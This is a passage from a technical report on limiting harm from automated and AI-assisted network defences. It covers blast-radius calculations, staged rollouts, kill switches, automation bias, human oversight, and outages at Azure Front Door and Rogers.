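
harm = *N* × *s* × *T*,

where *N* is the number of users the fault would affect if it reached the whole network, *s* is the share of them it does reach, and *T* is the time it takes to detect and reverse the fault. The table applies this to a filter update that cuts off everyone it reaches, on a network with 10 million users.

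| Rollout | Reversed in 10 minutes | Reversed in 190 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of users | 1 million user-minutes | 19 million |
| All users | 100 million | 1.9 billion |

The longer time is close to the length of Cloudflare's main outage in November 2025. The worst case does 1,900 times as much harm as the best because the rollout is 100 times as wide and the reversal takes 19 times as long. A small rollout often shortens *T* as well, because engineers can compare the affected servers with healthy ones.

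The formula treats a minute without video as equal to a minute without emergency calls, so operators need separate limits for the most important services.

### Trials without enforcement

An operator can first run a new filter in detection-only mode, which logs what the filter would have blocked but lets everything through. This reveals many false positives before they harm anyone. If the filter wrongly flags a share *f* of legitimate addresses, the probability that it flags none of *n* independent ones is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*f*. To be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.05%, the operator needs to test about 6,000 known legitimate addresses and find none flagged. A large provider has plenty of addresses, but confirming that they are legitimate takes time.

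The network goes without the new filter's protection for the days or weeks of the trial. Operators also learn little from a trial in a quiet week about how the filter would perform during an attack, when servers slow down and real customers start retrying. And because the filter never blocks anything, the trial doesn't test the code that installs and removes rules, where several of the faults described earlier occurred.

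### Caps and protected lists

A cap prevents software from taking any action above a certain size without approval. Deciding what to measure is difficult. If an operator forbids rules that drop more than half of a customer's traffic, the cap will block the correct response to the DNS flood against the shop, because 800 of the 840 Mbps arriving is hostile. A better cap limits the *ordinary* traffic a rule may drop, for example to 1% of what the shop received at the same hour last week. This cap would block a rule against all TCP traffic but should allow the rule against large packets from port 53. It would not protect new visitors who come to the site because of a news story, since last week's traffic doesn't include them.

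Caps on single actions also don't prevent harm that builds up gradually. Cloudflare's faulty task in February 2026 withdrew customers' prefixes one after another, so an operator needs a limit on the total over a period as well. That limit can still fail if one item matters far more than the others. Nokia describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025, when a timing error in conventional automation deleted one DNS record. A major database service was unreachable for three hours, and the resulting failures took 14 hours to clear. A cap on the number of deletions would have allowed this one, but a rule against deleting a service's last working record would probably have stopped it.

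For emergency calls and the operator's own control connections, the cap should be zero. Operators can put this traffic on a protected list that no automatic rule may override. Checking the list takes almost no time, but staff have to keep it current, and equipment that handles emergency traffic separately can fail separately. In September 2025, an engineer at Optus took a firewall out of service for an upgrade. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, the network automatically rerouted ordinary calls around the firewall but not calls to 000, the emergency number. An independent review blamed staff for not following procedure. The outage shows why operators should test emergency calls directly, since ordinary calls may work while emergency calls fail. It involved conventional equipment and human error, so it is not evidence about AI.

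In *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, a July paper from Ericsson, Sharma (2026) proposes grading automated actions by criticality so that riskier ones face stricter checks.

### Rules that expire

Automatic expiry limits *T*. If a faulty rule reaches 1% of the 10 million users and expires after ten minutes, the harm stops at 1 million user-minutes even if nobody notices the mistake. Expiry would also have removed the blackholes that Nawrocki and colleagues suspected operators had forgotten.

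When a rule expires during a long attack, protection lapses unless the controller renews it. But if the controller keeps renewing a rule on the same mistaken evidence, expiry no longer limits the harm. An operator could allow three renewals, for example, and then require a person to confirm the rule.

If the timer runs on a central controller and the controller must remove each rule, a rule stays in place when the controller loses contact with the router, much as one Azure device kept attracting traffic in July 2024. A timer on the router avoids this problem, but if the controller crashes during a real attack, every rule will expire within minutes and the flood will return.

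### Staged rollout at Azure Front Door

Operators usually release new software and settings in stages, first to a few servers called canaries and then to larger groups. Automated health checks between stages measure errors and delays. If either rises too far, the system stops the rollout and restores the last version that worked.

Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for distributing web traffic, already had all of these safeguards when it failed twice in October 2025. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain what went wrong and how Microsoft redesigned the system. They describe both outages as configuration faults. They don't mention machine learning, but the case is relevant to AI because a new model or its data files would need a similar release process.

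The first fault began on 7 October, when a customer's change triggered a defect that produced incompatible configuration data. The protection system stopped the data from spreading. Two days later, engineers bypassed that system while cleaning up the data by hand, and the data crashed servers. Microsoft estimates the effect on availability at about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

On 29 October, a different incompatible configuration passed every health check. Servers loaded it and reported success, but crashed later when a background task cleared old configurations from memory. By then, the configuration had reached every site. The system had also saved it as the "last known good" version, which it would restore after a failure. An early Microsoft review, quoted in InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage*, attributed the outage to a defect that let deployments bypass safety checks. The December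 account by Tiwari and colleagues is more detailed and probably more reliable.

Engineers began restoring an earlier configuration at 17:40 UTC, according to InfoQ, but customers did not fully recover until 00:05. On each crashed server, the process that managed the others had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about four and a half hours. Rollback had to wait for these restarts, so *T* was much longer than the time needed to send out a good file.

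A rollout stage can catch only faults that appear before it ends. Front Door used to send customers' settings around the world in five to ten minutes, which left little time for each stage. Microsoft has since added stages and lengthened the waits between them, so a change now takes about 45 minutes. Servers must also finish processing a configuration before they report success, which Microsoft expects will reveal incompatible data within ten seconds at each stage. Manual cleanups must pass the same checks as other changes, and engineers can return to any earlier saved version with one click.

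Other changes protect a server that receives a bad configuration anyway. If the managing process crashes, the processes that serve customers keep running with their previous settings. Microsoft also designed a component called Food Taster, which it planned to have in production worldwide in January 2026. Food Taster first loads each new configuration in an isolated process that carries no customer traffic, and the rest of the server loads it only if that test succeeds. This should catch configurations that crash a server, but not ones that load properly and then send traffic to the wrong place.

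Health checks can also miss faults that affect few people. In a 1% rollout to 10 million users, a fault that affects one user in 10,000 harms ten people, too few to noticeably change the error rate. The full rollout would then harm 1,000 people.

### Kill switches and fallbacks

A kill switch lets staff stop an automated system before they know why it is doing harm. Microsoft did something similar on 29 October, when it blocked all configuration changes to Front Door. It kept the block until 5 November while it added safeguards. The block reduced the risk of another outage, but customers could not change their own routing or firewall rules for a week.

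Stopping the software from taking new actions does not reverse earlier ones, and removing every rule during an attack would let the flood back in. Operators therefore need separate controls for stopping the software and removing its rules. Staff also have to be able to reach these controls during an outage. Microsoft's first step in InfoQ's timeline, at 17:26, was to move its management portal off Front Door so that administrators could log in again. A kill switch can also be faulty, as Cloudflare found in December 2025.

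An operator who switches off a learned filter can fall back on fixed rules. These are easier to predict but usually less precise, and they can become outdated while nobody relies on them. If an engineer set the shop's limit at 50,000 packets a second and normal traffic has since grown tenfold to 62,500, the fallback would block customers as soon as it was switched on. Keeping the fixed rules running in detection-only mode would reveal this problem in advance.

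The system also has to detect when the model fails. A crash is obvious, but a score of zero for every request can look valid unless another program monitors the scores. Tolay proposes keeping the model and the policy logic in ordinary programs, where administrators can inspect and change them, and giving the operating system's kernel only short packet-handling rules. This would make it easier to replace the model without changing the part that drops packets, although Tolay has not tested the design.

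Some fallbacks replace a whole service. Microsoft has connected some of its critical services to a separate set of Front Door servers that runs on a day-old configuration. The delay gives engineers time to find a fault before it reaches the backup, but the backup lacks the latest changes. Microsoft also advises customers with critical services to prepare a route that avoids Front Door. That route helps only if it can carry the traffic that suddenly moves to it. For future mobile networks, Alves and colleagues recommend "islanded" operation, in which part of a network keeps working after it loses contact with the rest.

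### Deploying defences quickly

Many of these limits also slow defences. A Front Door customer's firewall rules go through the same process as other settings, so a rule written during an attack may need 45 minutes to take full effect. Cloudflare reports that 96% of attacks end within ten minutes.

The blast-radius formula can show when a staged release is worth the delay. Suppose an attack keeps 200,000 of the 10 million users offline, and a new filter would restore their service. Delaying the filter by 45 minutes adds 9 million user-minutes of outage. If the filter is faulty, an immediate global release causes 1.9 billion user-minutes of outage, while a staged release that stops at 1% causes 1 million. The staged release is better if the probability of a fault is above 9/1,899, or about 0.5%. If the attack has cut off half of all users, 225 million user-minutes are lost to the delay and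 the threshold rises to about 12%. A well-tested filter should be less likely to fail than that, though a rushed one might not be. The calculation assumes that the first stage reveals the fault, which did not happen at Front Door on 29 October.

Operators try to balance speed and safety by releasing changes more slowly when they can affect more customers. Microsoft releases new versions of Front Door's software over two to three weeks. It releases attack signatures, which all customers share, daily and waits more than 12 hours between stages. Customers' settings could spread within minutes because each change was meant for one customer. In October, however, these settings crashed servers that thousands of customers shared. Microsoft planned to divide the service into smaller cells by June 2026 so that one customer's settings could not affect the others.

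Attack filters can similarly act within seconds because engineers test the filtering software and its types of rule slowly and in advance, so during an attack the software only fills in details such as the address, port and rate. A rule for 203.0.113.10 can reach every router in seconds and still harm only the shop and the people trying to use it. But this depends on a check that the rule applies only to that address, because a wrongly entered prefix length could extend it to the whole network.

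### Estimating an action's effect before taking it

A cap limits the size of an action but does not predict its consequences. *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking* (Namyar, Ghavidel and colleagues, 2025) presents SWARM, a method that estimates how each possible response to a fault would affect connections across a data centre, and then ranks the responses. An earlier version, *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023), describes the method in detail.

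One cloud provider's software disabled any link that lost more than about one packet in a million, provided that at least half of the switch's upward links still worked. In an emulated network with a link that lost about one packet in 100,000, this rule cut the slowest connections (the 1st percentile) to 3.6 Mbps. They ran at 14.2 Mbps when the faulty link stayed in use, because the other links then carried less traffic. After a second cable failed, the best response was to switch the first faulty link back on, which the provider's software would never have done.

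SWARM estimates the effect of each possible action in several steps:

1. Engineers or monitoring software supply a map of the network, the fault's location and severity, any earlier responses still in force, and a list of possible actions.
2. SWARM generates random sets of connections from past statistics on when connections start, how much data they carry and which servers communicate.
3. For each set, it draws many possible paths through the network. The experiments used 32 sets of traffic with 1,000 path samples each.
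4. It estimates the speed of long connections in intervals of 200 milliseconds. Each gets its fair share of the busiest link on its path, unless packet loss limits it to a lower speed.
5. For short connections, of up to 150 kilobytes, it multiplies the number of round trips by the time each one takes, including queueing.
6. It combines the results and ranks the actions by the operator's priorities, such as the completion time of the slowest 1% of short connections.

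Namyar and colleagues compared SWARM's choices with the best available action in each case. When two links lost packets, the most common kind of failure at the provider, SWARM's choice made the slowest short connections at most 0.1% slower than the best action did. The closest competing method made them up to 79.3% slower. Namyar and colleagues report this as a 793-fold improvement, but the ratio is large mainly because SWARM's error was close to zero. Across all measures, SWARM's choices were within 9% of the best in common failures and within 29% in harder ones. In more than 35% of cases, it recommended doing nothing, an option many automatic systems don't include.

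These results are good evidence that fixed caps can lead to bad choices. They come mostly from a small emulated network with traffic and link speeds scaled down 120 times, plus one failure pattern tested on physical equipment with about 30 servers. They do not show how well the method would work in a telecom network. SWARM also needs the type of fault as an input, and it ignores temporary effects such as the packets a switch loses while restarting. It relies on past traffic, which probably contains few examples of a self-sustaining overload.

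For a data centre with 16,000 servers, SWARM finds the best action within five minutes. This is fast enough for a faulty link that may take days to replace, but too slow for most DDoS attacks. A filter can make a cruder estimate in seconds by testing a proposed rule on recorded traffic, but the records may omit important traffic. If the shop receives one DNS answer a second and routers sample one packet in 1,000, ten minutes of records would contain 0.6 answers on average. The probability of finding none is *e*^(−0.6), or about 55%, so a rule that blocks all the shop's DNS answers might appear harmless. An hour of records would reduce that probability to about 3%.

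A network digital twin is a software copy of a live network, updated with telemetry, on which engineers can test an action before applying it to the real network. TypoNet, described in the previous section, has a similar purpose, but its rules do not match all of the network's behaviour, and a rare action might depend on behaviour that the rules get wrong.

A twin that models how equipment should behave will also miss hidden software defects. It could have predicted that moving Teams traffic would increase the load on Microsoft's shared gateway, but not that a lock would make the servers fail below their rated capacity. Running the real software in the twin might reveal such a defect, if the test also reproduced the same hardware and load. This setup makes the twin more expensive and slower to use, and the live network may change before the test is finished.

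## What human operators can oversee

People still have to set caps, judge whether a staged release looks healthy and decide when to stop the software with a kill switch. How well they do this depends on how much time they have, what they can see and how recently they last did the software's work themselves.

### Approval, supervision and review

An operator can require a person to approve each action before the software takes it. This works for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and not urgent, such as deleting a cloud environment or changing how core routers exchange routes, but most attack filtering is too frequent and urgent for it. Cloudflare's systems stopped about 198,000 network-layer attacks a day in the third quarter of 2026. At two minutes per approval, reviewing them all would take about 6,600 hours of work a day, or more than 800 people on eight-hour shifts, and many of the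 shortest attacks would still end before the approval came.

Under supervision, the software acts at once and a person can stop or reverse it, but that person first has to understand what is happening. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, notes that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. If an engineer in a NOC needs even 15 minutes, a mistaken ten-minute block will end before they can judge it. Supervision works better against mistakes that last or grow, such as a forgotten blackhole, or the Cloudflare task that withdrew customers' prefixes for 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it.

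For the fastest decisions, people can only write the policy in advance and review a sample of the results afterwards. The policy includes thresholds, caps, protected lists and expiry times. Review is good at finding repeated mistakes. If 1% of blocks share a recognisable fault and staff check 100 random blocks a day, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example within three days. But staff cannot help the users the software blocked in the meantime, and they would probably miss a fault that affects one block in 100,000, however serious.

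| | Approval | Supervision | Policy and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a person decides | Before each action | While the action is in force | Before deployment and after the event |
| Suitable decisions | Deletions, core routing changes, risky repairs | Long diversions, blackholes, gradual rollouts | Blocks and rate limits that last seconds or minutes |
| Main weakness | People approve mistakes | People notice late | Help comes too late for the users affected |

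Under dynamic reliance, an operator switches from approving individual blocks to setting the policy for automatic blocking just as an attack begins. If the attack lasts for hours, the operator can approve this switch once instead of approving thousands of blocks. For shorter attacks, the operator has to authorise the switch in advance.

Another compromise is a veto period, in which the software announces an action and carries it out after 60 seconds unless someone objects. This helps only if someone is watching and can understand the proposal within a minute. Otherwise it delays the defence without adding oversight.

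### Approving what the software recommends

Requiring operators' approval prevents harm only if they reject bad proposals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

One of the most relevant experiments tested a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*). Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts, randomly assigned to three groups, classified queues of 25 emails. A control group of 52 worked without the agent, 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that an agent was involved.

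The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible justification. The table shows how often analysts classified the emails correctly.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts without the agent | Analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly "malicious" | 82% | 88% |
| Correctly "not malicious" | 65% | 86% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | 52% | 46% |
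| Wrongly "not malicious" | 83% | 54% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, the share of analysts who missed the threat rose from 17% to 46%. Some of this reliance was reasonable, because Bono had told the analysts that "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time. If every correct answer counts equally, seeing these verdicts did more good than harm as long as fewer than 42% of them were wrong. The limit falls to about 15% under Bono's scoring, which gave four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one.

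Wrongly blocking an internet user is comparable to wrongly calling an email malicious. The two groups did not differ significantly on emails that the agent had misjudged in this way, and Bono concludes that analysts do not accept such verdicts without question. But analysts who saw the verdict accepted 54% of these mistakes. If engineers did no better with traffic, they would approve about half of the wrongful blocks. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the trial could also have missed a moderate effect of the agent.

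These results suggest that review is less valuable than in the earlier calculation for repair agents. That calculation assumed that an engineer stops four out of five harmful proposals, which makes a 15-minute review worthwhile when a harmful mistake would add more than three hours to the outage. If the engineer stops only half, the threshold rises to five hours. Sorting emails is a different task from judging a router command, so the one-half figure is a caution rather than an estimate for a NOC.

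Automation bias may be weaker when experts do their usual work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The three that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of the bias, and all four studies that did not find it used experts on suitable tasks. Bono's trial is an exception, although its analysts faced planted errors and earned more for working quickly.

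In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice. They corrected a wrong judgement in 29 assessments and replaced a right judgement with a wrong one in 38 (about 7%). The 7% is not comparable with Bono's 46%, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was correct. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. An engineer approving filters during an attack might face the same problem.

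Background also seems to affect how people respond to wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, the West Point sample had about 61% lower odds of following it, after adjustment for differences such as age and trust in AI. The academy selects its students, so the comparison does not show that training caused the difference.

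Redesigning the approval screen is easier than changing the habits of the people who use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If an engineer can approve a block with one click but has to write an explanation to reject it, more wrongful blocks will probably get through.

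Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, tried to make checking easy in a working security operations centre at a large university. Such a centre investigates possible intrusions, as a NOC investigates faults. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during the 14-month study and built an agent that gathers evidence and drafts a report. The agent can only read data, so a failed run wastes an investigation but doesn't change the systems the centre relies on. Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months, and they made the final decision on each case.

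Analysts reused the agent's output in more than 90% of the closing reports. Banstola and colleagues found that adoption depended heavily on how easily analysts could verify the results, for example from screenshots of each lookup. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, but that estimate relies on their own reports of how long manual work took. High reuse could mean that the output was good and well checked, or that analysts accepted it too readily, so reuse alone does not measure oversight. Still, the study suggests that software can collect the evidence while people make the decision.

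### Losing practice and awareness

People who supervise automated mitigation have to notice when it goes wrong and then take over. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both tasks harder. She based this on earlier studies and examples from industry, not on an experiment of her own.

Research shows that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an automated traffic manager can keep moving users off failing servers, so that service looks normal until the remaining servers run out of capacity.

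A person cannot check every decision of a computer that works faster and weighs more factors than the person can. Bainbridge concluded that people can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Operators of a traffic filter would therefore watch whether purchases are completed or calls succeed, instead of trying to verify each decision to block traffic.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Suppose a NOC has 20 engineers and its software needs a manual takeover four times a year. If one engineer leads each takeover, the average engineer leads one every five years. If better software halves the number of takeovers, the interval rises to ten years. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training for this reason. She also reported a concern that supervisors of the automated plants of her time still relied on skills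 they had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would lack those skills.

A 2014 meta-analysis tested this trade-off by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the degrees in each experiment and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ranking matched people's performance. Tau runs from −1, when more automation always goes with worse performance, to +1, when it always goes with better performance.

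| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off was sharper in the six experiments that compared software that analyses information with software that chooses an action. Average tau was +0.68 for normal work and −0.90 after a failure. But at most four of the six measured performance after a failure, so more data could easily change the second average. Tau measures how consistent a trend is, not how large, so −0.90 does not mean that people performed 90% worse.

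Bainbridge's points about memory and attention should apply in a NOC because they concern people in general. The numbers from the experiments are less likely to transfer, since most participants were students who had practiced a simulated task only briefly. NOC engineers work in teams, and when they take over, they usually find and remove a bad rule rather than steer traffic by hand. They can also sometimes switch off a filter and investigate, whereas a pilot has to keep the aircraft flying.

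Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. They prefer to derive design principles from evidence gathered in those workplaces. Field studies like the one by Banstola and colleagues provide that kind of evidence, though a single university office differs greatly from a national network. The experiments still support having engineers regularly choose some actions themselves as a precaution.

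### Rogers, July 2022

Oversight can also fail when software classifies something as not needing close human review. This happened before the outage at Rogers, a Canadian operator, on 8 July 2022. More than 12 million customers lost mobile or fixed-line service, and electronic payments and many emergency calls failed. The fullest public account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review published by Canada's telecom regulator with some details removed.

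Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases and rated the first change as high risk. An algorithm that took the success of earlier phases into account then lowered the rating to medium and, for the sixth phase, to low. Low-risk changes did not need extra scrutiny, senior approval or laboratory tests.

In the sixth phase, staff wanted to tidy up the configuration of the distribution routers, which link customers' access networks to the core, so they deleted a filter. The filter had limited which routes passed from BGP into Rogers' internal routing protocol. Without it, the distribution routers sent the core routers far more routes than they could hold. The core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept, so they ran out of memory and processing power and crashed. Rogers' mobile and fixed-line networks both failed because they shared this core. Xona Partners call the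 shared core a common design choice, not a flaw.

| Time since the change (hours:minutes) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Staff delete the filter at 4:43 a.m. |
| 0:02 | Core equipment begins to fail |
| 0:47 | The incident manager starts a conference call |
| 1:17 | Rogers' technology chief tells two competitors about the outage and warns of possible cyberattacks |
| 2:07 | Staff reach the NOC |
| 3:56 | Rogers notifies the companies that run emergency call networks |
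| 4:11 | Rogers first informs customers, on Twitter |
| About 14:00 | Engineers identify the cause |
| 15:49 | Rogers restores service to a first group of customers |
| 26:17 | Official end of the outage |

The diagnosis took 14 hours largely because engineers could not reach the equipment. The network they used to manage the routers ran over the core that had failed, and the NOC had no backup connection from another company. Rogers had to send technicians to the sites, and at first nobody could read the failed routers' error logs. Most staff also had Rogers phones and home internet, so they struggled to contact each other. Almost five hours into the outage, the company sent out SIM cards from competing networks.

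Rogers had made several changes that night, so engineers had more than one possible cause to consider. They first reversed the wrong change, and they concentrated on the core routers that had crashed instead of the distribution routers that were overloading them. The routers had no automatic rollback, but Xona Partners say it is unclear whether rollback would have helped with the distribution routers.

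Many phones stayed connected to base stations that could not complete an emergency call instead of switching to a competitor's network, as also happened in the Optus outage.

Rogers handled the recovery better than the diagnosis. It let phones back onto the network gradually, so that millions of them would not overload it by registering at once. Rogers had learned this from an outage in April 2021. However, Rogers had not fully extended the improvements it made after that outage to the core network.

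The outage shows how an automated risk rating can remove human checks before anyone knows they are needed. It provides no evidence of how often a learned model would misjudge a change, because a person made the faulty change and Xona Partners do not describe the risk algorithm as AI.

### Why earlier successes did not make the change safe

The algorithm treated success in earlier phases as evidence about the sixth. This would be weak evidence even if all the phases had been alike. A type of change that fails 45% of the time will still succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so five successes cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. An operator would need about 300 successes in a row to show, at the same confidence level, that the rate is below 1%.

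The phases also differed. A successful change shows that its own steps worked, but it gives little evidence that a later change will work if that change deletes a different safeguard. Only an earlier phase that also removed the filter could have tested what happens without it.

The algorithm also gave too little weight to the possible harm. Past success can lower the estimated probability of a failure, but it does not reduce the harm a failure would cause. If 12 million customers could lose service for 26 hours, the worst case is 312 million customer-hours of lost service. Even if the probability of that outage is one in 1,000, the expected loss is 312,000 customer-hours, which easily justifies a few days of testing.

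Xona Partners say that industry practice treats such routing changes as high risk regardless of earlier results. Rogers' new algorithm would also classify them as high risk, because of their type. Xona Partners consider this an improvement, but point out that the algorithm is complex and that its performance will be clear only once it is in use.

Rogers' audit of the change missed the error, and another reviewer might have missed it too. A laboratory test would have been more reliable, but only if the test routers carried as many routes as the real ones.

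An operator could give an AI agent too much authority by relying on its overall success record. If an agent has restarted 500 programs without trouble, the operator has good evidence about restarts but little about deleting databases or changing core routes. Keeping a separate record for each type of action would prevent the operator from permitting a dangerous action because the agent had succeeded at an easy one. The operator should also exclude outcomes that nobody checked, because undetected mistakes would otherwise count as successes.

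### What an engineer needs in order to step in

Engineers need to see what the software has blocked and why. For a traffic filter, a useful display would show the rule and its source, the start time, the customers affected and a sample of the blocked traffic. It should also show when each measurement arrived, because old telemetry can make a failed router look healthy. A single core failure can trigger thousands of alarms, and Rogers has since introduced software that suppresses unnecessary ones so that staff can concentrate on those that are important. Engineers should still be able to look up the suppressed alarms, in case the software hides an important one.

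Operators also need authority to act on what they see. If a night-shift engineer has to wake a director before switching off a filter, the filter may block customers for another half hour. An engineer who expects blame for letting in an attack, but not for leaving a bad filter running, also has a reason to wait. A written rule can reduce both problems. For example, it could let anyone on duty suspend a filter if completed purchases fall by half and no flood is visible. The rule should protect engineers from blame if they follow it and turn out to be wrong.

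Practice has to include realistic failures. Rogers held drills before the outage, but they did not reveal that staff lacked working phones or that the NOC lacked a backup line. Rogers has since had staff talk through imagined incidents, and Xona Partners recommend going beyond these discussions. An operator could disconnect the NOC from the main network for an hour and have engineers remove a faulty rule. Bainbridge suggested letting people control a process by hand for a short time in each shift, or using a simulator where this is impractical. She also warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

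None of this helps if engineers cannot reach the equipment. After the outage, Rogers built a physically separate management network and bought connections from other companies for the NOC and other important sites. It also gave everyone on its incident teams SIM cards from competitors. Xona Partners recommends satellite links as a further backup.

Even with separate cables, operators can lose access if the login system depends on the failed network. Cloudflare's staff found this in November 2025, when their own security systems kept them from some tools. An independent route into every router also gives an intruder another way in, so operators have to protect it as carefully as the main one.

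### Fewer staff and fewer human errors

Telecom operators are cutting jobs as they automate. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (7-13 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that Vodafone Germany will cut about 2,300 roles over two financial years while it expands its use of AI, including for analysing network disruptions and developing solutions. Virgin Media O2 announced thousands of job cuts days earlier. These totals do not show how many network engineers will leave, since Vodafone's plan also covers sales and customer service.

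The trend began before current AI. In June 2021, Light Reading calculated that 20 large operators in the Americas and Western Europe had lost about 230,000 jobs in five years, roughly 12% of the total. It attributed most of the losses to asset sales and ordinary downsizing, and thousands to automation.

Automation could prevent some human mistakes. At Rogers, a person deleted the filter, and an automatic check could have stopped the change. Supporters of automation argue more broadly that involving fewer people leads to fewer mistakes. Neil McRae, then BT's chief network architect, told a conference in 2021 that "humans just are the problem" and that BT's network had performed better with less human involvement during the pandemic. But Light Reading gives no figures for BT's improvement. People also often intervene when a network is already faulty or changing, so more trouble at those times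 does not prove that they caused it.

Automation also moves some errors from the people who run a network to the people who design its software. Bainbridge made this point in 1983, and the Rogers risk algorithm is an example. The outage that prompted Light Reading's article, at the content delivery company Fastly, began when a customer's settings change triggered a hidden software bug. Calling this human error blames the customer for a fault in the software.

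Counting only people's errors also leaves out what they contribute when procedures fail. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in how people work is an indispensable asset as well as a source of mistakes. During the Microsoft Exchange outage, the recovery software could not restart a mostly failed gateway, and engineers had to work out a different sequence of steps.

Staffing plans based on average workload can leave too few engineers for a major outage. Keeping one seat in a network operations centre (NOC) occupied around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40. If software handles 90% of routine tickets, a network operator might reduce ten seats to one and keep four or five people instead of 42. But a national outage may still require dozens of engineers at once, some of them at remote sites.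 On-call staff and contracted engineers from equipment suppliers can cover part of this gap if they know the network and practise on it. The operator could also keep more engineers than the routine work requires and use their spare hours for drills, manual work and reviews of what the software has blocked.

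## How failure risks are assessed and regulated

Drills and spare engineers help with failures of any kind. Before letting software block or reroute traffic, an operator should also work out which failures to expect, test for them and decide how to measure the harm. Regulators require some of this work, but most of their rules cover networks in general and have no provisions specific to AI.

### One hazard, from cause to control

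In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a system could do harm before anyone switches it on. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from actions instead of broken parts. For each action the software can take, engineers ask what would happen if it failed to act, acted when it shouldn't, acted at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late. The method suits automated mitigation because a filter can do harm in any of these ways without a component breaking.

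The table gives a worked example of one such hazard, a filter that blocks emergency calls. A phone on a modern mobile network starts a call by sending signalling messages, which are ordinary packets, to the servers that set up calls.

| Step | Wrongful blocking of emergency calls |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action | The filter limits signalling traffic from one region when there is no attack |
| Cause | Power returns after a storm. Hundreds of thousands of phones reconnect at once while many people call for help, and the learned baseline includes no similar surge |
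| Effect | 60% of call attempts fail, including emergency calls. Phones still show a signal, so they may not switch to a competitor's network |
| Detection | Software makes ten test calls a minute over the emergency route and raises an alarm if three fail |
| Response | Software removes the filter's rules for that region and accepts no new ones until an engineer approves them |
| Prevention | Emergency signalling is on a protected list, and a cap limits how much ordinary signalling a rule may drop |
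| Remaining risk | The protected list is out of date, or the test calls take a different route from real ones |

The detection step needs the most care, because a sharp fall in signalling after the filter acts looks like a successful defence. Suppose people in the region make 20 emergency calls a minute and 12 of them fail. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each call fails independently.) If software makes one test call a minute and waits for three failures in a row, it takes nine minutes on average to raise the alarm, by which time about 109 emergency calls have failed. If it makes ten test calls a minute and raises the alarm when at least three of them fail, it has an almost 99% chance of detecting the problem in the first minute. But if 1% of test calls fail for unrelated reasons, this second method raises a false alarm about once every six days, and the region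 loses its filter each time.

The Optus failure of September 2025 showed that the test calls have to follow the emergency route. They should end at a test line agreed with the emergency service, so they don't occupy the people who answer real calls.

A hazard analysis covers only the hazards people think of, and they usually assess each one separately. The Exchange outage happened only because a hidden defect, missing capacity and a rerouting decision occurred together. A list of 30 such conditions contains 4,060 possible groups of three, far too many to discuss.

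Operators also have to act on the hazards they identify. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Telstra, Verizon, AT&T* (2026) describes a nationwide mobile outage at Telstra that began with a software fault in a server that keeps network time. At the start of the year, the server's manufacturer had warned that the clock would end up almost 20 years out unless the server was upgraded or replaced. Telstra admitted to a government inquiry that it had ignored the warning. All the other Australian operators received the same warning and reportedly acted on it. This was a conventional failure, and recording the warning with a named owner and a deadline might have prevented it.

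### Replay, adversarial tests and fault injection

Replaying recorded traffic through a filter takes few resources and lets an operator compare two versions of the filter on exactly the same packets. But a replay doesn't include the retries that users would send after the filter dropped their requests. An operator can therefore use a replay to count wrongful blocks reasonably well and still underestimate the trouble they cause.

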